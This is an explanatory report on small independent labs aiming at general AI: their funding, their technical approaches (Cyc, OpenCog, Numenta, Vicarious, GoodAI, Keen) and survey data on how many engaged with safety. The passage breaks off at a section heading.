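# Small independent general-AI labs and their role in AI safety

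## What is a small independent general-AI lab?

A small independent general-AI lab is an organisation that tries to build a machine with roughly the same range of mental abilities as a person, is not part of a large technology company or university, and employs at most a few dozen researchers. Such companies and nonprofits have existed since the 1980s, many of them funded by one founder or a few patrons. They include the Singularity Institute, which began in 2000 with the aim of building such a machine but soon turned its attention to the dangers; GoodAI, which a video-game developer started in Prague in 2014; and OpenAI in its first years, before it became one of the world's largest AI developers.

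### The basic terms

Most AI systems are narrow, meaning they do one kind of task. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do little else. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can learn and carry out roughly the full range of mental tasks a person can.

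The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that would rival the human brain and could take the place of human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). He was suggesting a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, who has led several small general-AI projects.

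People still disagree about how capable a system must be to count as general AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a single well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0 to 100% across ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines AGI more loosely, as AI that can match humans at most cognitive work. Fitzgerald and colleagues set a lower bar still, allowing that an AI could be general without being very sophisticated. Some researchers reject the idea of general intelligence altogether. According to VentureBeat's profile of GoodAI, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that even human intelligence is a bundle of specialised systems, so there is no general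 intelligence to build. This disagreement matters less for classifying labs, which depends on what their founders say they are trying to make.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Writers on the subject often expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and the better version then does the same. The system that starts the process would not have to be general, though most people assume it would be.

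AI safety is work to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, by accident or by misuse. Alignment is the part of that work that tries to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Stopping a criminal from using an AI system to plan an attack is a different kind of safety work, because the system may be doing exactly what its user asks.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and most of it comes from specialised chips. It is expensive, and the most capable systems need a great deal of it. These systems include language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and have been the basis of most leading AI systems since 2020. A large lab is a developer with thousands of staff and compute on the scale of the leaders, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind today.

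A race is a competition to build general AI first, in which developers gain by cutting safety work. Suppose proper testing takes six months. A developer who skips it finishes six months sooner, and a careful rival must skip it too or accept second place. Both might have preferred that everybody test.

### Three tests

Whether an organisation counts as a small independent general-AI lab depends on its aim, ownership and size. The answer can change from year to year, so any classification applies only at a given date.

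An organisation passes the aim test if it says it intends to build general AI. This excludes companies that make narrow products and institutes that only study the risks. An organisation can state this aim without pursuing it. Fitzgerald and colleagues found so many projects that professed a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it that they listed these projects separately.

A lab passes the ownership test if no large technology company or university owns it. DeepMind stopped passing in 2014, when Google bought it. An owner can redirect a lab's researchers, merge them into another team or close the lab, and it brings its own goals for the work. The academic projects in the 2020 survey mostly listed advancing knowledge as their goal, and they had done relatively little work on safety. A donor or minority shareholder does not count as an owner, but can still influence the lab.

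A small lab has at most a few dozen research staff. This limit is imprecise, partly because labs rarely report researchers separately from engineers and office staff. The exact number is not very important, because few labs have stayed near the limit for long and the range of sizes is wide. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that the largest general-AI projects of 2020 had over 100 times the personnel of the smallest.

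### Where the money comes from

A lab with nothing to sell needs someone willing to pay for research that may never work. Labs have five main ways to raise money, and each comes with different expectations.

The simplest source of funding is the founder's own fortune. The lab doesn't have to persuade a board or write an application, and the founder can wait as long as they like for results. But the lab takes on the founder's priorities, and it has to find other funding if the founder loses interest or runs short of money.

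Patrons give a lab money without taking shares because they believe in its mission, and they can decline to renew their funding. Most of this money can come from one patron. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, had received over $14.7 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The other two funders listed there gave nearly $900,000 and a little over $670,000, so Open Philanthropy provided about nine-tenths of the three funders' total.

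Venture capital can supply far larger sums. Investors buy shares hoping to sell them for more, so although they may wait years, they eventually need the lab to have a product, a buyer or a stock-market listing. A chipmaker that invests has a further interest, since the lab may spend much of the money on its chips.

Under a contract, a company or government agency pays for a particular piece of work. The lab keeps its shares, but its researchers spend time on the client's problem, which is usually much narrower than general AI. Military money is a partial exception, because the military connections that Fitzgerald and colleagues could trace mostly involved basic research, with some tactical applications.

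In a public token sale, a lab sells digital tokens, which are entries in a shared online ledger that buyers can later spend on the lab's services or resell. Buyers usually get no shares and little say in how the lab is run. But the lab has to build a service that gives the tokens a use, and it has many holders who watch the price every day.

### Four labs against the tests

GoodAI clearly fits the description. Marek Rosa, who had made money from the games of his studio, Keen Software House, put $10 million into general-AI research in January 2014. The project started inside the studio, according to Welcome to the Jungle's *GoodAI*, a profile on a jobs site, and Rosa announced it as a company in July 2015. It was arguably independent even before then, since the studio was itself independent and not a large technology company. GoodAI's *About* gives the company's long-term goal as general AI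 that will automate mental work in science, technology and business. Staff counts vary by source and date, but all are small. AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* reported 30 researchers about a year after the announcement, VentureBeat later reported around 20 researchers and engineers, and the jobs site lists 38 employees of all kinds.

OpenAI at its launch in December 2015 also qualifies, with two complications. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit and named nine founding members, a small group that included Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. The first complication is that OpenAI stopped short of promising to build general AI. It predicted that AI would eventually match people on virtually every intellectual task, said that nobody could tell when, and hoped to be a leading research institution by then. That seems close enough to qualify,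 though a strict reader could object.

OpenAI's funding is the other complication. Nine backers, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing business, committed $1 billion, a hundred times what Rosa had put into GoodAI. Amazon is one of the largest technology companies, but its backing gave it no ownership of OpenAI, which was a nonprofit. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. By 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues counted it among the four largest general-AI projects in the world.

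The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, passes the aim test at its founding and fails it later, but it is hard to say exactly when that changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky came to see between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. This shift doesn't settle the date, because an institute working on alignment may still mean to build the aligned system itself. MIRI clearly fails the test now, since it wants AI development to stop altogether until someone has solved the alignment problem.

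Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, is the hardest lab to classify by these tests. It aims past general AI, at superintelligence, and has promised to make nothing else. Its staff still numbers in the dozens. It had hired over 50 people by August 2026, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. It has also raised more than $7 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion, and its backers include Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Both are among many investors, so the lab passes the ownership test. But it would be a stretch to call it independent of them in every sense, because it ran mainly on Google's chips until its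 deal with Nvidia in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

A lab with $7 billion and about 50 employees has about $140 million per employee, while GoodAI, with $10 million and 30 researchers, has about $330,000 per researcher. Headcount clearly doesn't measure resources. It is still a better test of size than budget, because a budget ceiling would have to change whenever the price of compute did, and because several of the arguments about small labs and safety depend on how few people work at them.

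### Why such labs might matter for safety, and why they might not

The usual argument for these labs is that, without a product to ship, they have one less reason to hurry their testing than a company with a product deadline. OpenAI made this point in 2015, when it described its research as "free from financial obligations". *Superintelligence is within reach*, Safe Superintelligence's 2024 founding statement, likewise says that the company's business model insulates safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

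These descriptions state an intention, which pressure from investors can undo. Globes reported in August 2026 that some of Safe Superintelligence's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. A lab can also hurry without a product. GoodAI's spokesman told VentureBeat that it wanted safe general AI "as fast as possible". Safe Superintelligence also plans to advance its systems' abilities as fast as possible, provided that safety stays ahead. That condition is useful only if the lab keeps to it when a rival is close behind.

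A stronger argument, at least on the historical evidence, is that small labs can pursue ideas that respectable institutions avoid. General AI was one such idea. It was a founding ambition of AI research, but most of the field gave it up for narrower problems because it was so hard. Another was alignment, which the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) took up more than a decade before the problem had that name. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to treat the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. It also says that its efforts failed and that the problem is not on track to be solved in time. Still, a product team or university department in 2003 would probably not have put most of its researchers on alignment.

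A small lab may also influence AI safety through people and methods that move elsewhere. A lab of 20 may never build general AI and still train someone who later runs safety work at a lab of thousands, or develop a method that the larger lab adopts. Sutskever went from research director of the nine-person OpenAI to head of a team there that worked on aligning superintelligence, and then left to start another small lab. But such moves don't necessarily help safety. Gross, who was Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, left in 2025 for Meta's new superintelligence group, and presumably took what he had learned about building such systems with him.

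The most obvious reason for doubt is compute. Ten million dollars buys little of it, and a lab that cannot afford large systems cannot test whether its safety methods work on them. A method that works on a small system may fail on a large one, where the behaviour it was supposed to prevent may first appear. Funding on the scale of Safe Superintelligence's eases the problem but makes a lab dependent on its chip supplier. That company's deal with Nvidia should raise its compute tenfold, and Sutskever said at the time that the lab had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and needed a big Nvidia computer to scale it up.

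Outsiders also see very little of what small labs do. Customers, journalists and regulators look at a large lab's systems every day, but a lab without a product can keep nearly all its work private. As of 26 November 2026, Safe Superintelligence had released no model, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's forecast *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). Nvidia saw the lab's closely guarded research before investing, which NVIDIA (2026) called "rare access", so those who have judged the work include an investor that is also a supplier. Secrecy may well be sensible if the research is dangerous, but it prevents everyone else from checking whether safety is ahead of capabilities.

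Finally, a small lab's safety policy is mostly the judgement of a few people. This can go well, as when the Singularity Institute reversed course within about three years because one of its founders changed his mind. Such a reversal would be remarkable in an organisation of thousands, but he could just as easily have kept his original view. At GoodAI, Rosa was the chief executive, directed the research, did some of the programming and had provided the money. A colleague who thought the work was becoming unsafe would have had to convince him, with nobody above him to appeal to.

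## How did these labs expect to build general AI?

Most of these labs expected to reach general AI by finding the right design for a mind and running it on computers they could afford. They disagreed about the design, and between 1984 and 2022 their founders tried logic, combinations of learning methods, models of the brain's cortex, school-like lessons, and trial and error.

### Cycorp

Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a Texas research consortium funded by American computer and electronics companies. He spun the project out as an independent lab, Cycorp, at the end of 1994.

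Lenat thought that computers lacked common sense and that people would have to type it in. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). Hardly anyone writes such things down, because every reader already knows them. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and by running its own scientific experiments, according to a history by Yuxi Liu quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025).

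*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff found facts to enter. They read random text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. For example, if someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. So Cyc needed to know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. Before entering a fact, the staff made it as general as they could while keeping it usually true, so "horses have heads" became "animals have heads".

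Cyc then drew conclusions by logical inference. Suppose a parent sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc is asked whether the parent is smiling. Cyc has rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the parent is not smiling and combines this assumption with the rules, two statements at a time. After several steps it reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption and answers yes. These steps also serve as an explanation of the answer, and a person can check each one.

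Cyc's rules are only usually true, so arguments built from them become less reliable as they get longer. Cyc often built arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, such an argument would hold only about 37% of the time.

Speed was a bigger problem. Lenat wanted a logical language rich enough to express anything people say to each other, including statements about what one person believes another person wants, and nobody knows a fast general method for reasoning in such a language. Cycorp therefore added specialised reasoners for particular problems, such as solving quadratic equations or working out whether one place lies inside another. Cyc had 20 of them by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Cycorp kept the general reasoner as a last resort, but switched it off around 2013 after noticing that it had run out of time on more than a million queries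 in a row. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. This is awkward for a general-AI project because people had to write the specialised reasoners, sometimes after asking human experts how they solved a problem so quickly.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. The work took about 2,000 person-years, close to his estimate. But Cyc ended up with about 30 million rules, 60 times his higher figure, and still had not started to learn by itself, as he had predicted it would. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and finds "no evidence of its general intelligence", adding that Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial use after 31 years. The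 software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Cycorp's secrecy may explain some of the missing evidence, but a generally intelligent system would probably have been hard to hide for 40 years.

### Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel thought no single method would be enough to build general AI. He co-founded Webmind in New York in 1997 with investors' money from the dot-com boom. After it failed in 2001, he started Novamente, which was funded largely by contract work. In 2008 he founded the OpenCog Foundation to coordinate an international team of developers working on open-source software (Goertzel, 2021, *Goertzel CV May 2021*).

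The common idea was that several programs, each with its own way of learning or reasoning, would share one store of knowledge. OpenCog's store, the AtomSpace, was a network of linked items that could hold both logical statements and the contents of neural networks. The developers planned to connect it to a vision system called DeSTIN, which could recognise handwritten digits, and to MOSES, which evolved small programs by generating many variants, keeping the ones that fitted the data best and varying those again. Another program, RelEx, used hand-written rules to analyse sentences.

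Goertzel hoped the parts would help each other when one got stuck, which he called cognitive synergy. A vision system that cannot tell whether a shape is a cup or a bowl might identify it as a cup if the language system has just recorded a request for tea. A design like this is hard to test before it is finished, because poor results from one part don't refute it when the other parts are supposed to make up for them.

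OpenCog's 2011 timeline ran through a series of developmental stages and ended with "full-on human level AGI" in 2019–2021. Progress was quick at first, and the developers built chatbots, characters in virtual worlds and some robot software. But Goertzel and Yu acknowledged in a later roadmap, *From here to AGI*, that designs of this kind "remain partially implemented and inadequately tested".

In January 2019, as the period for human-level AI began, Matt Mahoney reviewed the project on a mailing list for general-AI researchers. He wrote that DeSTIN and MOSES had never run on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems, and that RelEx was brittle and could not learn effectively from ordinary text. He added that the AtomSpace worked poorly when spread over many computers and that the developers had never integrated it with the rest. Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, agreed,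 replying that the two of them were "on the same wavelength". Goertzel accepted some of the points but thought that Mahoney exaggerated the need for huge amounts of hardware and understated the speedup possible from better algorithms.

The timeline was clearly wrong. The design is harder to judge because nobody finished it. But small teams could not finish it between 1997 and 2019, so it is not very useful to a small team, even if it is sound.

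### Adaptive AI and Numenta

Peter Voss, who had made his money in business software, founded Adaptive AI in 2001 and paid for much of the early work himself. He wanted to build a single learning engine rather than a collection of separate programs. It would learn continuously from interaction, a few examples at a time, and build new concepts from ones it already had. The technology's best-known early use was in automated phone calls for businesses. Voss published few measurements of the engine itself, and success with phone calls would not show that the same engine could learn something quite different.

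Numenta based its approach to AI on the brain. Jeff Hawkins, who had created the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded it in California in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George, and provided much of the early money himself. Hawkins believed that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, repeats much the same circuit everywhere, whether for sight, sound or language. If so, anyone who worked out that circuit would have a general learning algorithm. He thought the circuit's main function was to predict what comes next.

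Numenta's software, hierarchical temporal memory, represents each input by a small number of active cells out of thousands. In a melody, for example, each note has its own group of cells, and the notes that came before determine which cells in the group become active. The same note therefore produces different patterns in different tunes, and each pattern leads to a different prediction. If the software did not predict the next note, that note's whole group becomes active and the software adjusts its connections. It can learn this way from a continuous stream of unlabelled data.

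The obvious use for Numenta's approach was detecting unusual events, such as a server about to fail. Numenta published a benchmark for this in 2015, and its own detector scored higher than the others it compared. Numenta had an advantage because it designed the test, but the bigger limitation is that detecting odd readings from a server is very far from general AI.

### Vicarious

Dileep George left Numenta and co-founded Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2010. Its early funding was venture capital, some of it from Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. The founders planned to reach human-level AI by starting with vision and borrowing from neuroscience the assumptions the brain seems to make about the world before it learns anything.

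The result was the recursive cortical network, which Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) contrasts with neural networks that learn from scratch. The recursive cortical network assumes from the start that images contain separate objects in front of a background, and that an object has an outline and a surface. It builds a letter A from pieces of outline, which combine into larger pieces and then the whole letter. Each piece can shift a little, so the model tolerates distortion, but links between neighbouring pieces make them shift together, which keeps the outline connected. Because the model represents each letter as an object, it can also work out which strokes belong to which letter when two overlap.

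Vicarious tested its method on CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep out automated programs. In 2013 the company announced that it had beaten them, and stressed that the method used "relatively minuscule amounts of data and computing power". George and his colleagues did not publish the details until 2017, when *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency* appeared in *Science*.

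One model solved 66.6% of the puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. A CAPTCHA counts as ineffective if a program can solve 1% of its puzzles, so all four were ineffective. When the team tuned a model to one style, accuracy rose to as much as 90%. People solve 87.4% of reCAPTCHAs, according to Inside Science, so the general model was well behind them and the tuned model was roughly as accurate as people.

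Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* reported that Vicarious' recursive cortical network needed only five training examples per character for its reCAPTCHA score. HotHardware's *AI Inspired By Human Visual Cortex Demolishes Annoying CAPTCHA Prompts* reported that comparable neural networks needed 50,000 times as many. Vicarious itself gave a figure of 300 times for reading text in photographs, so the size of the advantage depends a lot on the comparison. The network also coped when the researchers changed the spacing between letters, while conventional networks trained on CAPTCHAs did badly after small changes.

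This is the best evidence that any of the seven groups produced for its approach, partly because Vicarious released code and listed its datasets. But the evidence concerns letters, which assumptions about outlines and surfaces suit very well, and it is not obvious what the equivalent assumptions would be for planning a journey or following an argument. Vicarious called the work a small step. It justified the choice of test with Douglas Hofstadter's view that a program as flexible with letterforms as people are would need full-scale AI, and said it was still far from meeting that standard. The company later worked on robots and became part of Alphabet.

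### GoodAI

Marek Rosa, who had put $10 million of his own into GoodAI, thought a machine should learn in the order a pupil does. *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, his 2016 position paper with Feyereisl, describes intelligence as a tool for finding solutions to problems, and skills as what shortens the search. A machine that has learned simple skills should be able to use them to learn harder ones, which the paper calls gradual learning. GoodAI planned a "School for AI", with a curriculum of tasks in a simulated visual world, and a roadmap of the skills a human-level machine would need. Under this view even chess was still unsolved, because a program that plays it well hasn't necessarily built its ability on simpler skills.

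In 2017 GoodAI ran a public contest to find a system that could learn this way. Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, set out the rules. Write ρ(α, T) for the number of steps that a system α needs to complete a task T, α₁₂ for the same system after it has learned tasks 1 and 2, and α₁₂₃ for the system after it has also learned task 3. Gradual learning then requires

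ρ(α₁₂, T₃) < ρ(α, T₃),

so that the first two tasks make the third quicker to learn. The system must also not forget:

ρ(α₁₂₃, T₂) ≤ c · ρ(α₁₂, T₂),

where c is a constant. After learning task 3, it should still manage task 2 about as quickly as before. The organisers conceded that the first condition does not prove gradual learning has occurred, though they thought it was good evidence that earlier tasks had helped.

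Each competing system exchanged bytes with a program that sent back rewards. The tasks began very simply and progressed to deciding whether strings of characters followed a rule. Although they are easy for an educated person, they are extremely hard for a system that starts with no assumptions and gets little feedback. To move on to the next task, a system had to solve several examples in a row, each within a time limit. Entrants could practise on a public set of tasks, but the final test used a different set. The winner would be the system that finished the test in the fewest steps within 24 hours. A second category was for people who had a promising idea but no working system.

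The jury named no winner. According to GoodAI's *Round results*, the jury split a $7,000 second prize among four finalists to reward their effort: the former astronaut Dan Barry, the software engineer Andrés del Campo Novales, the physicist Andreas Ipp and the computer scientist Susumu Katayama. Rosa and Feyereisl had proposed a prize of millions of dollars for a full solution.

The result suggests that gradual learning was as hard as GoodAI had said, but not that GoodAI's approach was right, because the contest tested other people's systems. It also doesn't show what the best researchers could have done, since $7,000 probably didn't draw many of them away from their own projects. In the second round, on avoiding a race, GoodAI asked for written proposals.

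### Keen Technologies

John Carmack, the programmer known for the game Doom, founded Keen Technologies in Dallas in 2022. According to Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Keen's first $20 million came from investors including Sequoia Capital and Daniel Gross, who later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, joined Carmack in 2023. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence* reported that they wanted a prototype showing "AGI signs of life" by 2030.

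Carmack deliberately avoided language models. Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for his 2025 talk, says that language models "can know everything without learning anything". He wanted a system that learns moment by moment from its own experience, as an animal does. He also thought most research made this kind of learning too easy. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises his complaint that researchers had become too comfortable with simulations that work like turn-based games, in which the world waits while the system decides what to do.

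Keen built a robot to play real Atari games. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera pointed at a small screen and three motors that move an ordinary joystick. The equipment cost under $1,000. The joystick responded about 165 milliseconds after a signal appeared on the screen, not counting the time the neural network needed to choose a move. That delay alone is roughly a human reaction time. The researchers ran the system on six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, with at least four runs of five and a half hours per game. It learned in all six, and nobody had to step in during about 145 hours of play.

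They then trained systems for six hours on one robot and tested them on a second robot of the same design. The systems performed worse in all six games. In Pong, the system moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball, presumably because the second robot's timing was slightly different. The researchers let the system keep learning on the second robot in two games, and it improved in both.

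This supports Carmack's view that a machine in the physical world should keep learning after its makers put it to work. It is weaker evidence for a new route to general AI, since the learning method was fairly conventional, a neural network that learned partly from stored past experience. Carmack acknowledged in his slides that learning several games one after another was much harder than learning them together. He also cited earlier work in which a network learned a new game better from scratch than by building on what it had learned from other games. Eight years earlier, GoodAI had offered a prize for solving much the same problem.

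### The bet on algorithms over compute

Nearly all of these founders bet that a better algorithm would matter more than compute. Their best argument was that the human brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn a new letter from a few examples. If evolution found an efficient method, perhaps a few clever people could find it too. *Stronger* (Craft, 2012), a thesis on researchers pursuing general AI, found that their approaches varied widely but all took the human mind as their model.

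A small team might even have an advantage if the problem was a missing idea. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent. Carmack described the field as "awash in capital, compute, and data" but still following fashions, and Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail* presented him as an independent competing against "groupthink". Looking for a missing idea was also the only approach most of these labs could afford, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of their case for it.

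Cycorp fits this description least well, because Lenat thought that enough hand-entered facts would matter more than compute or a clever learning algorithm.

The success of large neural networks weakened the case for both versions. From about 2012, networks trained on large image collections with graphics chips began to beat vision systems that relied more on human design. Language models followed, and they improved fairly predictably as developers added data and compute. By learning to predict text, they picked up much of the common sense that Lenat's staff had been typing in. In 2016 the best AI system scored 59.3% on an American school science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. About three years later, a system built on language models scored over 90% on the exam's multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams.

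In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that researchers keep trying to build their own understanding into AI systems, and that general methods that can use more compute keep overtaking those systems. His argument counts heavily against Cyc's rules and, to a lesser extent, against Vicarious's assumptions about outlines and surfaces. Vepstas made a similar point with an analogy to astronomy, where anyone can look at the sky through binoculars but important discoveries take something like the Hubble telescope.

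Algorithms also mattered. Almost all leading language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and without it the extra compute would have achieved much less. But the transformer's main advantage was that it could use many chips at once, while the small labs had been looking for algorithms that wouldn't need so many.

Their main reply is that large networks still learn inefficiently. A language model reads more text in training than a person could in thousands of lifetimes, and its network then stays fixed in normal use. Vicarious researchers wrote, in a paper quoted by TechTalks (2020), that efficient learning comes from "inductive biases", the assumptions a system has before it sees any data. Sutton wants less built-in knowledge than that, but he is just as critical of current networks. In July 2026 he and Khurram Javed left Keen to found Oak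 Lab, and he called today's deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient", as The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reported. They argue that the standard training method adjusts all of a network's connections after each error, so the network learns random noise along with real patterns. They propose a method that gives credit only to signals that help to predict something. They eventually want to build a system with a trillion adjustable connections that learns and plans on 20 watts.

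Lenat and Marcus focused their reply on reliability instead. They argued that language models produce what is plausible, while Cyc can show each step of its reasoning and the source of each fact. They proposed combining the two so that each could catch the other's mistakes. Their examples of language models' mistakes, such as ChatGPT's failure to say whether Romeo dies during the play, date from 2023 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

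The point about efficiency is largely correct, but it doesn't show that large networks cannot become general. A developer with enough money can pay for the inefficiency. Language models also turned out to be better at learning quickly than their critics expected. OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in the user's request, with no further training. Inefficiency is a more serious problem where experience is slow to collect, as with Keen's robot, which cannot play Pong any faster than the game runs.

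None of the seven groups showed that its more efficient method became more general as it was scaled up, and the bet depended on this. Even if one group had found such a method, it might not have stayed ahead for long, because a large lab that learned of the method could have run it with far more compute.

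## How many of them worked on safety, and did any law require it?

In 2020, a quarter of the world's known general-AI projects were visibly working on safety, and no AI law required it. California and the European Union have since introduced safety duties for AI developers, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Few small labs train models large enough for these laws to affect them.

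### Counting the projects

The 2020 figures come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank that has surveyed general-AI projects twice. Seth Baum's 2017 survey listed 45 projects. The 2020 survey, by Fitzgerald and colleagues including Baum, found 72 active projects.

Both surveys relied on public information. The researchers read the field's journal and conference proceedings, went through earlier surveys, and searched the web, Google Scholar and LinkedIn. In 2020 they added readers' suggestions, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. The wider search explains most of the increase in the number of projects found. Of the 39 projects new to the second survey, 24 had been active in 2017. The corrected total for 2017 is 70, so the field had hardly grown in three years.

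A project counted as active in 2020 if it had produced any visible update since the start of 2018, even if the update was only a blog post or the project later disbanded. There were too many groups working only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to examine one by one, so the survey left out any that did not say they were trying to build general AI. This was reasonable in 2020, but the survey may have missed some of the work that mattered most.

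Most of the 72 projects were small. Thirty had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and another 23 had roughly five to 15. The smallest seemed to be one person's hobby. Fifteen of the 72 were at least partly in universities, and others belonged to companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, so not all were small independent labs.

Many projects also didn't last. Of the 45 that Baum listed in 2017, 12 were inactive by 2020. Eight of these were university projects, which mostly ended when the lead researcher retired or moved to other work. One was DeSTIN, the vision system that OpenCog's developers had planned to use. Another of the 12, the Montréal company Maluuba, dissolved after Microsoft bought it.

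### How many worked on safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the projects into four categories. "Active" projects had dedicated efforts on the safety of general AI, while "moderate" ones acknowledged the issue but had no such efforts. "Dismissive" projects argued that the concerns were wrong or misguided. They marked a project "unspecified" if they could not find enough information to judge. They counted a project as active if it worked on some risks and dismissed others.

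| Engagement on safety | Projects in 2017 (corrected list) | Projects in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 4 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 39 | 38 |
| Total | 70 | 72 |

The researchers could identify a position on safety for 34 of the 72 projects in 2020. They found no stated position for the other 38, and few projects were openly hostile to safety.

A project could do very little and still count as engaged with safety. AGI Laboratory, a small American company, counted as active because its ethics webpage discussed safety at length. AGi3, the successor to Peter Voss's Adaptive AI, counted as moderate because Voss had mentioned "risks and dangers" in a 2015 interview. Monad and Susaro, two small companies, acknowledged risks but thought them implausible if developers built the system correctly. The 18 active projects are probably best understood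 as those that had done some safety work, regardless of its quality.

Of the 42 projects based purely at companies, 19 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with five of the 13 (38%) based purely at academic institutions. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that academic projects in particular had neglected safety, but these figures only weakly support that, since one more active or moderate academic project would have closed the gap. The company figure also includes some very large companies, so it doesn't describe small independent labs specifically. Three of the four purely nonprofit projects were active or moderate on safety, but four projects are too few to show much.

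A project's goals may matter more than its institution. Among projects whose only stated aim was to benefit humanity, 11 of 20 were active or moderate on safety, compared with four of 11 whose only stated aim was knowledge. These numbers are small too, and projects that publicize their good intentions may also be more likely to publicize their safety work.

The survey is limited because the researchers searched mainly in English and often had to use judgement to classify projects. They may also have missed projects that had not yet gone public. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no website until later, so the researchers guessed that they had missed about six in 2020.

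A lab that publishes nothing about safety may still be working on it. Researchers can also miss what has been published. In 2017 Baum marked Leabra, a project at the University of Colorado, as unspecified on safety because he had overlooked a paper, and the second survey changed this to moderate. Public statements can mislead too. Only three projects said that profit was a goal, although 45 were at for-profit companies.

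Still, safety work is good publicity, so a lab doing any would usually have reason to mention it. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought the data strongly suggested widespread neglect of safety, and that seems right. It is less clear how much this mattered, since one person with a hobby project and no realistic chance of building general AI may not need a safety programme.

These figures are six years old and predate the boom in language models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that 12 of 20 companies that had promised to publish safety policies had done so by December 2025. Most of the 20 are large, so this later count cannot update the survey.

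### The Seoul commitments

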